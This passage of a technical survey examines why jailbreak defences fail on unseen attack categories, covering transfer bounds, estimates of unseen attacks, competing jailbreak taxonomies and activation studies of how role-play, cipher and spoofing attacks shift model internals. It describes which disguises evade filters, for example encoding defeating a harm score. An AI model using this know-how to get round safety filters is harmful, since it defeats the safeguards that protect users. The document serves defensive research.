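The developer cannot measure V(h, T), because T includes the unknown attack, but an expansion function s can bound it using V(h, S). The function must satisfy V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor h that the learner might produce, and must shrink to zero as its input does. If such a function exists, making the features steadier under the known attack also lowers the bound for the unknown one.

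When the known attack is stage plays and the unseen one is ciphers, no function that is zero at zero can bound the variation under the wider set of attacks in terms of the variation under the known attack. Suppose the plain filter has one feature, which is 1 if it finds a forbidden question and 0 otherwise. Moving the question into a play leaves the feature at 1, so the variation under the known attack is zero, and so is the bound. Putting the question into cipher changes the feature to 0, so the variation under the wider set is positive and exceeds the bound.

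Dai and colleagues proved that an expansion function exists for a class of linear feature extractors when standard distance measures limit both attacks. For neural networks, they have only measurements. Across 315 saved versions of networks for each training attack, a straight line with a fairly small slope bounded the variation under the wider attack. But every attack in that comparison was a small change to pixel values, so it tested transfer only between similar attacks.

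They also added variation to the training objective as a penalty. For the network that had collapsed when the attacker could bend the picture, robust accuracy against that attack rose from 0.76% to 34.40%. When the attacker could use any of five attacks, it rose from 0.33% to 11.77%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88.49% to 85.21%. A larger network, trained against a different pixel attack, gained about as much against the full set but lost 13 points of accuracy on unaltered images. Steady features therefore help against some unseen attacks, but an attacker who could use any of the five still succeeded most of the time.

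### When categories come from a common pool

Domain generalization is the study of models that are trained on several sources of data, called domains, and then applied to a new one. Photographs, sketches and cartoons of the same objects are typical domains, and a category of attack can also be treated as one. Researchers usually assume that all the domains, including new ones, are drawn independently from the same distribution.

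Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, proved a bound for a learner with n training domains and m examples from each. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every model f in a class F satisfies

L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + 2R_mn(F) + 2R_n(F) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2mn) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n)

L(f) is the expected loss on a new domain, averaged over the pool, and L̂(f) is the loss on the training data. The R terms measure how easily the class F can fit random noise. Two of the terms depend on the total number of examples, mn, and the other two depend only on the number of domains, n, so adding examples to each domain doesn't change them.

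Putting δ = 0.05 into the square-root terms shows how much the split matters:

| Categories | Examples of each | Square-root term in mn | Square-root term in n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 1.66 |
| 60 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| 600 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 1.66 |

The loss in this theorem cannot exceed 1, so with six categories the bound guarantees nothing, even with a million examples of each. Peng and colleagues trained on roughly six categories with 1,000 examples each. Their defence might still transfer well to a new category, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

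An upper bound can be pessimistic, so a term in n does not prove that transfer needs many categories. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) give a lower bound in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*. Their learner must keep its error below a threshold τ on all but a small share of new domains. This is stricter than requiring a low average error, because an average of 25% can mean perfect results on three-quarters of domains and total failure on the rest.

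The number of domains needed depends on what the paper calls the domain shattering dimension, d. A group of domains is shattered if, for every choice of domains within it, some available classifier has error below τ − α on all the chosen domains and above τ on all the others, where α is a fixed margin. For example, stage plays and ciphers form a shattered pair if the available filters include one that stops both attacks, one that stops only plays, one that stops only ciphers and one that stops neither. The dimension is the size of the largest shattered group, so it counts how many domains a classifier can do well or badly on independently of one another. When all domains are similar enough by a measure the paper defines, d is 1.

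Dwork and colleagues proved that, after training on n domains, a learner fails on at most a constant times (d log² n + log(1/δ))/n of new domains. They also proved that, on a slightly enlarged family of domains, no algorithm can guarantee a share below a smaller constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n, even with unlimited examples from each training domain. Ignoring constants and logarithms, if five categories are independent in this sense (d = 5), a developer who wants failures on at most 5% of new categories needs training data that covers about 100.

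Nobody knows d for jailbreaks. If most attacks work by the same underlying mechanism, a few categories could be enough.

The upper bound also requires training that minimises the error on the worst training domain, as Dwork and colleagues' algorithm does. The developer therefore has to record which category each attack belongs to. Dwork and colleagues compare a classifier with 30% error on every domain and one with no errors on half the domains and 50% error on the rest. Training on pooled data selects the second because its average error is lower, although it fails badly on half the domains.

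Their guarantee assumes that a single classifier has acceptable error on every domain in the pool. Other theorems instead make an assumption about the distance between domains. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives a bound that includes a term for the average distance between training and test domains, and more training data does not reduce that term. For categories that never overlap, such as plays and ciphers, the distance is at its maximum. The term is then at least 2.35, but the loss cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no information in the case where a developer would want it.

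Experiments on images mostly show that training on more domains helps. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) compares training on one, two and three domains, and on six made by mixing pairs of the original three. The gap between test error on a new domain and training error generally shrank as the number of domains grew. However, the gap fluctuated when the new domain was photographs in one dataset, and hardly changed when the new domain was clip art in another. The experiments used few domains, and the artificial mixtures did not add new kinds of picture.

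### Estimating the share of attacks still unseen

A developer who logs attacks can estimate, without knowing d, the probability that the next attack belongs to a category absent from the log. This probability is called the missing mass. The Good–Turing estimate of it is the number of categories that appear exactly once in the log, divided by the number of attacks logged.

*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) derives the estimator by a leave-one-out argument. If a logged attack had arrived last, its category would have been new only when no other attack in the log shared it. If the attacks are independent draws from one source, each was equally likely to arrive last, so the share of logged attacks whose category appears only once is a fair estimate of the chance that the next attack belongs to a new category.

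Suppose a category makes up a share p of all attacks. The probability that it appears exactly once among n logged attacks is n·p·(1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n leaves p·(1 − p)^(n−1), which is the probability that n − 1 attacks fall outside the category and the next one falls in it. Summing over all categories gives the expected missing mass after n − 1 attacks. The estimate is therefore slightly too high for a log of n attacks, by at most about 1/n on average.

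In an invented log of 500 attacks, 12 categories appear exactly once. The estimated share of future attacks from unseen categories is then 12/500, or 2.4%, so about 24 of the next 1,000 attacks should come from them. The developer can't tell from this estimate whether those 24 attacks would belong to one new category or to 24. If the defence lets through 1% of attacks in known categories and every attack in new ones, its overall attack success rate will be about 3.4%, with most of the successful attacks coming from the new categories.

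The estimate also has a sampling error. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimator's worst-case mean squared error between 0.608/n and 0.617/n. For 500 attacks, that is a typical error of 3.5 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself. The worst case arises when a large share of the log consists of categories seen once. If six more categories appear twice in the invented log, the typical error is closer to one point. A better formula would gain little when a log has a long tail of rare categories, since *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) shows that Good–Turing already converges at close to the best possible rate in that case. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator is reliable in relative terms for every possible distribution, so an estimate of a very small missing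 mass can be off by a large factor.

### Where the estimate fails

The assumption that future attacks come from the same source as past ones is a bigger worry than sampling error. Attacks arrive in campaigns. If one red teamer submits forty versions of one trick, the log has forty entries but only one independent discovery, and the estimate comes out too low. When someone publishes a new technique, it may make up half of the following week's attacks, while the estimate from the previous week's log is still 2.4%. The log can also miss the same attacks as the defence. If the developer records only the attacks that the filter flagged, a category that the filter never catches will never appear in the log.

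The estimate also depends on how finely the developer divides the same 500 attacks into categories. Suppose nine of the 12 categories seen once are unusual ciphers, and the developer files them under an existing category called "encoding". That leaves three categories seen once, and the estimate falls to 0.6%. If the developer instead keeps all 12 but splits a role-play category of forty attacks into forty separate scenarios, 52 categories are seen once and the estimate rises to 10.4%. A single category called "jailbreak" gives 0%, and treating every distinct prompt as its own category gives 100%. The estimate is useful only if the categories match what the defence can and cannot generalize across.

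Even with the right categories and a stable source, the 2.4% describes only average traffic. An attacker who finds that the filter blocks role-play and ciphers will stop using them and look for something outside the log. If the filter fails on unseen categories, that attacker succeeds every time, even if the missing mass is 0.1%. The categories that matter most to such an attacker may not have been invented yet, so they have no share of past traffic to estimate.

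## Sorting jailbreaks into categories

How finely a developer divides a log of attacks into categories changes both the estimate of what is still unseen and the meaning of "one example per category". Researchers have published dozens of taxonomies, or schemes for dividing attacks, with different boundaries between categories.

### What a category has to do

A defence fitted to one stage-play jailbreak will stop others in that category only if they are alike in whatever the defence checks. A guard model that checks prompts uses their wording, while a probe uses activations, which may group attacks differently from how a person would. A filter that checks only answers does not receive the disguised question, so a play and a cipher that both lead the model to write "purple" in plain text belong to one category for that filter.

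Two people who apply the same rules to the same attack must also put it in the same category. Otherwise the number of categories in a log depends on who keeps it, and an attack that one developer sets aside for testing may be in another's training data under a different name.

The MLCommons benchmark relies on the first condition. When an attack produced a faulty prompt, Maple and colleagues replaced the prompt with one from a different attack in the same category, treating the two attacks as interchangeable. They tested at least one mechanism in each of their eight categories but not all seventeen mechanisms, so a category's result may come from a single mechanism. MLCommons (2026) warns that each mechanism can take many surface forms and that a benchmark needs several variants of each mechanism.

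### Three ways to build a taxonomy

In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) built the taxonomy that the benchmark uses. They classified attacks only by how the attacker manipulates a single prompt, ignoring the harm requested and the attacker's intent. They searched papers and practitioners' lists from 2015 to 2025 for attacks, drafted a tree of categories from existing knowledge, and tried to place every collected attack in it. If an attack fitted two places or none, they sharpened the definitions, and if that failed, they split or merged branches. They stopped when a full pass changed nothing and every attack had exactly one place.

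The finished tree has four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms. The perturbation family rewords or misspells a request while keeping its meaning. Encoding abuse hides the request in a code or a rigid format. Overt carriers openly use role-play or a command to ignore the rules. Composition and ordering depends on how the parts of a prompt are arranged.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, began with the model instead of a collection of attacks. Their taxonomy, PIAtlas, covers prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides instructions that an application or a user gave the model. They held the attacker's request fixed and asked which other parts of the text could be changed to make the model comply. They found six and made each one a class:

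| Class | What the attacker changes | Share of benchmark attacks | Share of competition attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | the command itself, for example by cancelling earlier commands | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Structural spoofing | where the text appears to come from | 35.3% | 75.6% |
| Social engineering | the reason to comply | 29.5% | 66.6% |
| Scenario framing | the world or role in which the model acts | 13.6% | 4.3% |
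| Output coercion | the form the answer must take | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| Obfuscation | how easily an inspector can read the text | 5.4% | 68.7% |

The classes contain 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. The shares are based on attacks that Damianakis and Psounis labelled, and they add up to more than 100% because one attack can have several labels.

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) merged earlier jailbreak classifications and refined the result using a red-teaming exercise. In the exercise, 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. They produced 1,364 dialogues, mostly in Italian, of which 185 succeeded. The taxonomy has seven families: impersonation and fictional scenarios, privilege escalation, persuasion, cognitive overload, encoding and obfuscation, conflicting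 goals, and data poisoning. Data poisoning here means planting false premises or bad examples in the conversation, not in the training data.

The schemes agree on some attacks and scatter others:

| Attack | MLCommons family | PIAtlas class | *Guarding the Guardrails* family |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model must play a character | Overt carriers | Scenario framing | Impersonation and fictional scenarios |
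| The request is in cipher | Encoding abuse | Obfuscation | Encoding and obfuscation |
| The request is reworded | Perturbation | Obfuscation | Encoding and obfuscation |
| The request is cut into pieces to be rejoined | Composition and ordering | Obfuscation | Cognitive overload |
| An automated search adds a meaningless string | Perturbation | Usually obfuscation | "Automatic attacks", outside the seven |

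A developer using one example per top-level category would need three examples to cover the last four rows under the MLCommons scheme, but only one under PIAtlas. The claim that a defence can stop a category after one example is therefore much stronger under PIAtlas, which puts all four rows in the same category.

### Attacks that combine techniques

Maple, Tapwal and colleagues assign each attack to its dominant mechanism and leave out attacks in which no mechanism clearly dominates. Each attack in their taxonomy is therefore counted only once, but the cases that are hardest to sort are excluded. Using a single label also obscures which mechanisms appear in a defence's training examples. Suppose a user asks the model to act in a stage play and writes the character's lines in cipher. If this attack is labelled as role-play, a filter trained on the role-play category has been trained on a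 cipher, even though no cipher is recorded in the log.

Damianakis and Psounis label pieces of text instead of whole attacks. Each piece is the shortest stretch of words that changes one of the six parts, and an attack gets every label given to its pieces. In the ciphered play, the stage directions get the label "scenario framing" and the cipher gets "obfuscation".

To see how often attacks combine techniques, they merged twenty public datasets and removed 423,876 exact duplicates, which left 444,498 distinct attack instructions. They labelled only 8,663 of these. Templates (attacks without the specific request) from thirteen benchmarks make up 4,663 of the labelled set. The other 4,000 come from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adjust to its defences.

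The median benchmark template has two classes and three techniques. Every injection contains a command, and even a plain command counts as instruction manipulation, so a template with two classes usually has only one distinctive trick. If combining tricks requires three or more classes, about 23% of the benchmark templates do it, compared with 77% of the competition entries.

The competition is a better guide to attackers who face a live defence, though it is only one competition and the sample over-represents entries that got the assistant to act. Only about 1.4% of the distinct submissions achieved their goal, so the figures show what attackers try when a defence resists them and are not evidence that combinations work better.

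The students in Rome also combined techniques. Giarrusso and colleagues list the dialogues under seven families, and the family counts add up to 2,296 labels. Excluding the 110 dialogues with no technique, each dialogue falls under at least 1.8 families on average.

Jailbreaks that combine categories make it harder to leave one category out of training. The developer has to remove every attack labelled with that category, including those whose main category is different. Of the 252 benchmark templates that use obfuscation, only four belong to no other category. Instruction manipulation can't be left out, because that would remove 99% of the data.

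### Whether two labellers would agree

Claude Opus 5.5 assigned the PIAtlas labels using written definitions and boundary rules, and quoted the words that justified each label. Under one rule, a claim of authority in ordinary prose counts as social engineering, while the same claim made with a fake system tag counts as structural spoofing. Damianakis then labelled 300 attacks without seeing the model's answers.

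The two sets of labels had an F1 score of 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. F1 combines the share of assigned labels that were correct with the share of correct labels that were assigned. A perfect score is 1, and partial matches earn some credit. The two sets matched exactly on classes for 87% of attacks, but on techniques for only 56%. The class labels are therefore repeatable enough to organise a collection, but a claim about one exact combination of techniques relies on much noisier labels.

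The only human labeller had also helped to write the taxonomy. The agreement therefore shows that a model can follow the rules as one of their writers understands them, but not that two people who didn't help write them would agree with each other.

Giarrusso and colleagues got far weaker results when they asked GPT-5 to name the techniques in 91 successful jailbreak dialogues. On average, it recovered 22% of the human family labels without the taxonomy and 26% with it. The task was harder because GPT-5 had to judge which techniques were likely to make the assistant comply in its next turn, without seeing that turn. Still, a short description of each family was evidently not enough to reproduce the labels. The taxonomy helped more with the simpler task of detecting whether a user was attempting a jailbreak, raising the detection rate from 65.9% to 78.0%.

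### Categories that mix in something else

Many published attack categories do not describe how an attack works. Damianakis and Psounis took 1,488 categories from 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes and tried to map each to their six classes. They could map 779. The other 709, nearly half, describe something else, such as the attacker's goal, the channel that delivers the attack text or the method used to find it.

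Sorting by harm topic groups together attacks that work differently, although it is the most tempting of these options because developers already organise their policies by topic. A category called "questions about paint" would contain both the stage play about purple paint and the ciphered question about it. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues reject topic-based categories because a developer who sees a failure under such a label cannot tell which mechanism got through.

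Their own scheme sorts attacks partly by how the attacker found them. It divides perturbation into edits that a person makes by hand for one prompt and edits that automated rewriting or repeated probing produces for reuse. Both categories include rewording, so the same sentence could belong to either depending on who or what wrote it, and a filter that receives only the sentence cannot determine which. The split also seems to conflict with their stated rule that membership should depend only on observable properties of the prompt.

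The attacker's search method is still worth recording because it affects how quickly new variants arrive. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) gives each attack two labels. One describes the search, which ranges from writing a prompt in a single pass to running a loop that queries the target model and adapts. The other describes how the prompt packages the request, for example by rephrasing or encoding it. A developer can then fit a defence to attacks grouped by packaging and still count how many came from automated search.

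Mapping the 44 schemes also tested whether six classes are enough, and no category needed a seventh. But instruction manipulation accepts any command that meets no other definition, which weakens this support because few techniques could be left without a class. The researchers treat the result as evidence, not proof, and allow for classes to be added.

### Uneven categories

In the Rome exercise, impersonation and fictional scenarios appeared in 696 dialogues, or 51.0%. Conflicting goals appeared in 624, encoding and obfuscation in 139, and privilege escalation in 100. A filter trained on the pooled dialogues could therefore fail on privilege escalation with little effect on its average score.

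Those counts come from 48 students attacking one small model, mostly with prompts they wrote by hand. The students could use ready-made strings from automated searches but had no time to run a search themselves. Only 51 dialogues relied mainly on such strings. They had the highest success rate, 23.5%, but this figure is rough because it is based on 12 successes. The share of a collection that a category makes up does not show how dangerous that category is.

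One large source can also shape the totals. Agent Security Bench supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 benchmark templates in PIAtlas. Agent Security Bench made them by putting 400 tool names into five wrappers, so in construction they are closer to five attacks than to 2,000. About 38% of all the benchmark templates carry a single class, but the published counts imply that this would fall to about 22% without Agent Security Bench.

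### Whether attacks with the same label look alike

Damianakis and Psounis also tested whether attacks with the same labels resemble one another as text. They used an encoder, a model that turns each text into a long list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, and instructed it to represent each text's rhetorical strategy rather than its topic. A standard algorithm then sorted the 4,663 benchmark templates into 33 clusters without using the labels. They compared these clusters with the 631 combinations of classes and techniques in the labels.

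Their main measure of agreement is adjusted mutual information:

AMI = (I − E) / (H − E)

I is the mutual information, which is how much knowing an attack's cluster reduces the uncertainty about its label. E is the average value of I when clusters and labels of the same sizes are matched at random. H is the average uncertainty in the two groupings, and I equals H when the groupings are identical. Random matching therefore scores 0 on average and a perfect match scores 1.

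The AMI measures how much better a sorting is than chance, not the percentage of attacks sorted correctly. For example, if four stage-play attacks and four cipher attacks are sorted into two clusters, each with three of one kind and one of the other, six of the eight are in the right place. The mutual information (I) is 0.19 bits, the average from random sorting (E) is 0.11 and the entropy (H) is 1, so the AMI is only 0.08. It is this low because random sorting often does about as well with so few attacks.

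The encoder's clusters scored 0.51, about halfway between chance and perfection. But templates from one benchmark tend to share both wording and techniques, so simply grouping them by benchmark also scores well:

| How the templates are grouped | All 4,663 templates | Without Agent Security Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder told to represent strategy | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Same encoder without that instruction | 0.34 | 0.33 |
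| By benchmark, with no encoder | 0.40 | 0.32 |

Much of the headline figure comes from the five repeated wrappers. Without them, the best clusters score only 0.05 higher than a grouping that doesn't use the text.

The encoder could match templates by technique only within one source's style of writing. Two templates from the same benchmark landed in the same one of the 33 clusters 48% of the time if their techniques were identical, compared with 9% if their techniques were different. Templates with identical techniques but from different benchmarks shared a cluster just 0.2% of the time, compared with 4.8% for a pair chosen at random.

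This matters when developers fit a defence to a few examples, because those examples often come from one source. A filter that relied on the same features as this encoder could learn how one benchmark words a false claim of authority and miss the same claim worded differently in another. The test shows that attacks with the same label don't always have similar text, but it doesn't show that a guard model trained on labelled attacks would fail, since that model might learn better features. A developer who collects several examples of a category should take them from different sources.

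### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

PIAtlas describes injections, which differ from jailbreaks, so not all of its evidence applies to jailbreaks. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its target, the model's own safety training, and an injection by its method, using the attacker's text to override instructions from an application or a user. Some attacks fit both definitions. Getting a shop's chatbot to recommend a competitor is only an injection, because the model was never trained to refuse that. If a model has no other instructions, a role-play prompt that draws a forbidden answer from it is only a jailbreak.

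Researchers use the term "jailbreak" differently. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues treat jailbreaks as prompt injections that aim to evade safety policy. In the Rome exercise, three of the nine tasks had students make the model break rules in its instructions, for instance by revealing a hidden word. Those attempts are injections by the PIAtlas definition, although every dialogue in the dataset is labelled a jailbreak attempt.

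Damianakis and Psounis left out collections made up only of jailbreaks, so their shares, combinations and clustering scores are weak evidence of how common each construction is among jailbreaks. Scenario framing appears in 13.6% of their benchmark templates and 4.3% of the competition entries, while impersonation and fiction appear in half of the Rome dialogues. The two categories differ, since the Rome family also includes requests presented as academic research, but the gap is too wide to use one set of shares in place of the other.

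Vocabulary carries over between jailbreaks and prompt injections better than defences do. Personas, orders not to refuse and meaningless strings all came from jailbreak research, and PIAtlas has a category for each. But a filter that checks web pages or emails for hidden injections can treat any command to the model as suspicious, because a document shouldn't be giving the model commands. A jailbreak usually comes from the user, who is entitled to give commands, so the filter has to judge what the user is asking for.

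### When to split or merge

Maple, Tapwal and colleagues try to define a category more clearly before changing it. They split it only if it still mixes different manipulations, and they merge two categories if labellers cannot reliably tell them apart. When a new mechanism gets its own branch, old attacks should stay in their existing categories so that results from different years remain comparable.

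Damianakis and Psounis set four conditions for a new class of jailbreak. It must work through a part of the text that no existing class covers, and it must not be expressible as a technique of an existing class. It must appear in at least three independent public sources or incidents, and a different kind of defence must counter it. They would merge two classes if models turned out to process the parts of the text they work through in a single decision, or if one class could absorb all the other's techniques.

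For few-example fitting, the most important condition for a category is that a defence fitted to some of its attacks also stops the others, and a developer can test this directly. Stage plays and radio interviews can share a category if a filter fitted to either one also stops the other. If it doesn't, the developer should split the category and collect examples of both. The result applies only to the defence tested, so a guard model and a probe may need different category boundaries.

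Finer categories are harder to apply consistently and leave fewer examples in each. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) drew on 932 studies to divide attacks on language models into 507 categories. They derived 106 of these by reasoning about possible threats rather than from attacks in the studies, so developers have no published examples to start from in those categories. To check which areas existing benchmarks cover, they used a much coarser grid of 24 cells, with four targets and six techniques.

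## Checking whether different attacks work the same way inside the model

Attacks that look nothing alike as text may still change a model's activations in the same way. If they do, a defence that acts on activations could learn from a few examples of one attack and stop the rest. Two groups of researchers tested this idea and came to opposite conclusions.

### Evidence for a shared mechanism

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, collected 352 harmful requests and 26 types of jailbreak. They ran each request through a model twice, once in plain words and once inside a jailbreak, and recorded the activations in a middle layer at the last token of the instruction. For each type of attack j, they averaged the difference over 282 requests:

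v_j = average of [activations for the request inside attack j − activations for the plain request]

The result is a jailbreak vector, a list of thousands of numbers that describes how that type of attack typically shifts the model's internal state. Ball and colleagues built vectors only for attacks that worked, which left 12 to 14 attack types for each of four easily jailbroken chat models.

They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The average similarity between jailbreak vectors was between 0.49 and 0.66, depending on the model. As a check, they built one vector from translating requests into Italian, which rarely jailbreaks these models, and another from happy and sad statements. Both were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors than those were to each other, although the difference was smaller in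 one model, MPT 7B.

To interpret these numbers, suppose all the vectors have the same length, and each is the sum of a part common to every attack and a part specific to its own attack. Suppose also that all these parts are at right angles to each other. The cosine similarity of any two vectors then equals the common part's share of the squared length, so that share would be between a half and two-thirds.

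Similar vectors could still be a side effect, so Ball and colleagues intervened. They took 20 successful jailbreaks of each type that they had not used to build that type's vector. They ran these again while subtracting one type's vector from the activations at every token. The attack success rate was 100% before the intervention, and the table gives the average afterwards:

| Model | Random vector subtracted | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Jailbreak vector subtracted, without its harmfulness part |
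|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66% | 2% | 48% |
| Vicuna 7B | 57% | 2% | 40% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61% | 0.1% | 30% |
| MPT 7B | 71% | 5% | 7% |

These averages include each vector's effect on its own type of attack, but leaving that out changes little. On Vicuna 13B, 83 of 3,120 attacks (2.7%) still succeeded when the vector came from a different type of attack. The vector built from meaningless strings found by automated search stopped almost every attack written in ordinary language on the three models where Ball and colleagues could build it. Adding vectors had the opposite effect, making Vicuna 13B answer between 34% and 83% of plain harmful requests, depending on the vector, compared with 3% for a random one.

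The last column of the table shows a test of one explanation, that jailbreaks make a request seem less harmful to the model. Ball and colleagues computed a harmfulness vector from pairs of harmful and harmless questions with nearly the same wording. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks moved the activations away from this vector. Removing the harmfulness component from the jailbreak vectors made those vectors much less effective, except on MPT 7B. However, the attacks that reduced perceived harmfulness most were not the most successful. Reduced perceived harmfulness therefore seems to be a large part of the shared mechanism, but not all of it.

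Ball and colleagues left out jailbreaks that use base64 or ROT13, two standard ways of encoding text, so their evidence that different attacks work the same way inside the model does not cover the comparison between a jailbreak framed as a stage play and one written in cipher. Subtracting the vectors also lowered Qwen1.5 14B's score on a general knowledge exam by 16 percentage points, and this was the model where the intervention worked best. The exam does not measure how often the model refuses harmless requests, so part of the intervention's effect could be a general push towards refusing.

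### Evidence for separate mechanisms

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) tested whether probes could predict which attacks would succeed. The researchers applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, which the paper counts as 10,800 attempts (35 × 300 is 10,500), and ran them on five open-weight models. A judge model labelled each answer as a success or a failure. The probes were trained to predict that label from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The researchers used equal numbers of successes and failures, so guessing would be right half the time.

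When the training and test prompts used the same attacks, the probes' accuracy was above 80% on three models and at least 70% on the other two. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful attacks and left each one out of training in turn. Mean accuracy on the omitted attack was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning, where probes transferred consistently better. Kirch and colleagues concluded that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt, but added that a universal feature could still exist in a form their probes could not detect.

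Some of this drop could occur because the probe learns to recognise the disguise rather than why an attack works. Suppose attacks disguised as stage plays succeed 80% of the time and those disguised as ciphers succeed 20% of the time. A probe that recognises only the disguise can predict success for every play and failure for every cipher, and be right 80% of the time. It would have no basis for predicting whether an attack in a new disguise will succeed.

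The individual results are also noisy because most attacks rarely worked. On Llama 3.2 3B, the median attack succeeded on 2% of requests and the best on 14% (42 of 300). Testing on those 42 successes and an equal number of failures gives a standard error of about five percentage points, and the other attacks had even fewer successes. But transfer was poor across attacks and models, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

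### How both results can be true

Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal score is above zero, and a plain forbidden question scores 4. Every disguise lowers the score by 5, and a second effect, specific to each attack, raises or lowers it by up to 2. If the disguise is a stage play, the second effect might depend on how well the question fits the plot. If it is a cipher, the effect might depend on the length of the text. Disguised questions then score between −3 and 1, so some attacks succeed and others fail.

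Adding 5 back to the score stops every attack, whichever disguise it uses. The shift of 5 is the same for successful and failed attacks, so a probe can't use it to tell them apart. A probe trained to predict which plays succeed will instead learn about plots, which doesn't help it predict which ciphers succeed. Ball and colleagues measured the shift that attacks have in common, while Kirch and colleagues looked for what distinguishes successful attacks from failed ones.

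The choice between linear and non-linear methods explains less. Ball and colleagues used only linear methods, but Kirch and colleagues trained both linear probes and small neural networks, and both transferred poorly to new attacks. When Kirch and colleagues used their probes to steer the models, the small neural networks changed the models' behaviour more than the linear probes did. But they tested this steering on 100 plain harmful requests, so the results do not show whether features learned from one attack would stop another.

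The choice of models can't fully explain the difference either. The four main models in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* are older and much easier to jailbreak, but both groups also tested Llama 3.2 3B. On that model, subtracting vectors derived from three types of attack left between 9% and 18% of jailbreaks successful, compared with 57% for a random vector. The vectors transferred less well than on the older models, but the effect was still clear. Mistral may be an exception because jailbreak success on that model depends mainly on the request, so a probe can learn which requests succeed from any one attack and apply that to the next. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring the Wrong Thing* that a Mistral model answered 68% of harmful requests when they were asked plainly and 70% when they were placed inside a jailbreak.

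Predictions of whether an attack will succeed can also transfer to new attacks on a safety-trained model when the attacks are alike. Luo and colleagues put 100 harmful requests into five families of templates and ran them on Llama 3.1 8B, which Kirch and colleagues had also used. A classifier trained on success labels reached an AUROC of 0.930 on families seen in training and 0.875 on a family left out, but only 0.725 on a more varied public collection. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance. Luo and colleagues do not claim that the classifier would transfer between very different kinds of attack. The template test also included only 27 successes, and a second judge counted only 14 of them as successes.

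### Detecting harm instead of success

A safety filter can block every harmful request, including those the model would have refused anyway, so it does not need to predict whether an attack will succeed. If a predictor of attack success transfers poorly to new categories, that does not prove that filters will miss them.

A filter based on the model's internal signals of harm has a different weakness, in that it can block failed attacks more often than successful ones. Luo and colleagues trained a score to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, using the model's attention (the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others). Putting requests into templates raised the share of harmful answers from 5% to 27%, while the score's AUROC for detecting harmful intent fell from 0.936 to 0.803. Among the disguised harmful requests, the score usually ranked successful attacks below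 failed ones (AUROC 0.220). At a threshold with a false positive rate of about 5%, the filter blocked 42.5% of the failed attacks but only 14.8% of the successful ones.

This fits the finding that jailbreaks work partly by weakening the model's internal signal of harmfulness. Many attacks can therefore share a mechanism that makes them harder to detect, because the filter depends on that signal. A developer would do better to train on labels for whether an attack succeeded, or on the shift that a disguise causes, although Luo and colleagues' success classifier needed labels from the model it protected.

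This kind of score does even worse on encoded prompts. When Luo and colleagues encoded only the harmful prompts, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.89, which looks like good transfer to a new category. When they encoded the harmless prompts too, it fell to between 0.50 and 0.52. The score was responding to the encoding and contained no information about what the encoded text meant. For other changes of wording and language, the type of classifier mattered. Across all the altered test sets, two linear classifiers averaged 0.55 and 0.64, while one built from decision trees averaged 0.75.

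### Transfer across harm topics

A defence that transfers across topics, such as from weapons to fraud, may not transfer across attack methods, such as from role-play to ciphers. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer across topics in vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The attack adds an image to an openly harmful request, which often makes these models answer what they would refuse as text alone.

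Wei and colleagues averaged the model's activations over 50 harmful requests that it answered and, separately, over 50 that it refused. They defined a jailbreak direction from the refused average to the answered one. Their defence measures how far an image moves the activations along this direction. If this movement is a large enough part of the total change the image causes, the defence removes it and leaves the rest of the change in place.

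They fitted a separate direction to each of five topics and tested it on the other four, using LLaVA-1.5-7B. For comparison, they tested a general direction fitted on a mix of topics. The table shows the attack success rate averaged over the four topics that each single-topic direction had not seen:

| Topic used for fitting | No defence | Single-topic direction | General direction |
|---|---|---|---|
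| Animal harm | 87.0% | 16.1% | 14.3% |
| Financial harm | 83.5% | 10.7% | 9.5% |
| Privacy | 84.9% | 12.4% | 12.5% |
| Self-harm | 86.2% | 13.6% | 13.2% |
| Violence | 83.2% | 11.5% | 11.8% |

Each single-topic direction came within 1.8 percentage points of the general one, and two did slightly better. Requests about financial harm were the hardest to stop. Between 20% and 25% of them still succeeded under directions fitted on other topics, compared with 23% under the general direction, so the topic does not need its own examples.

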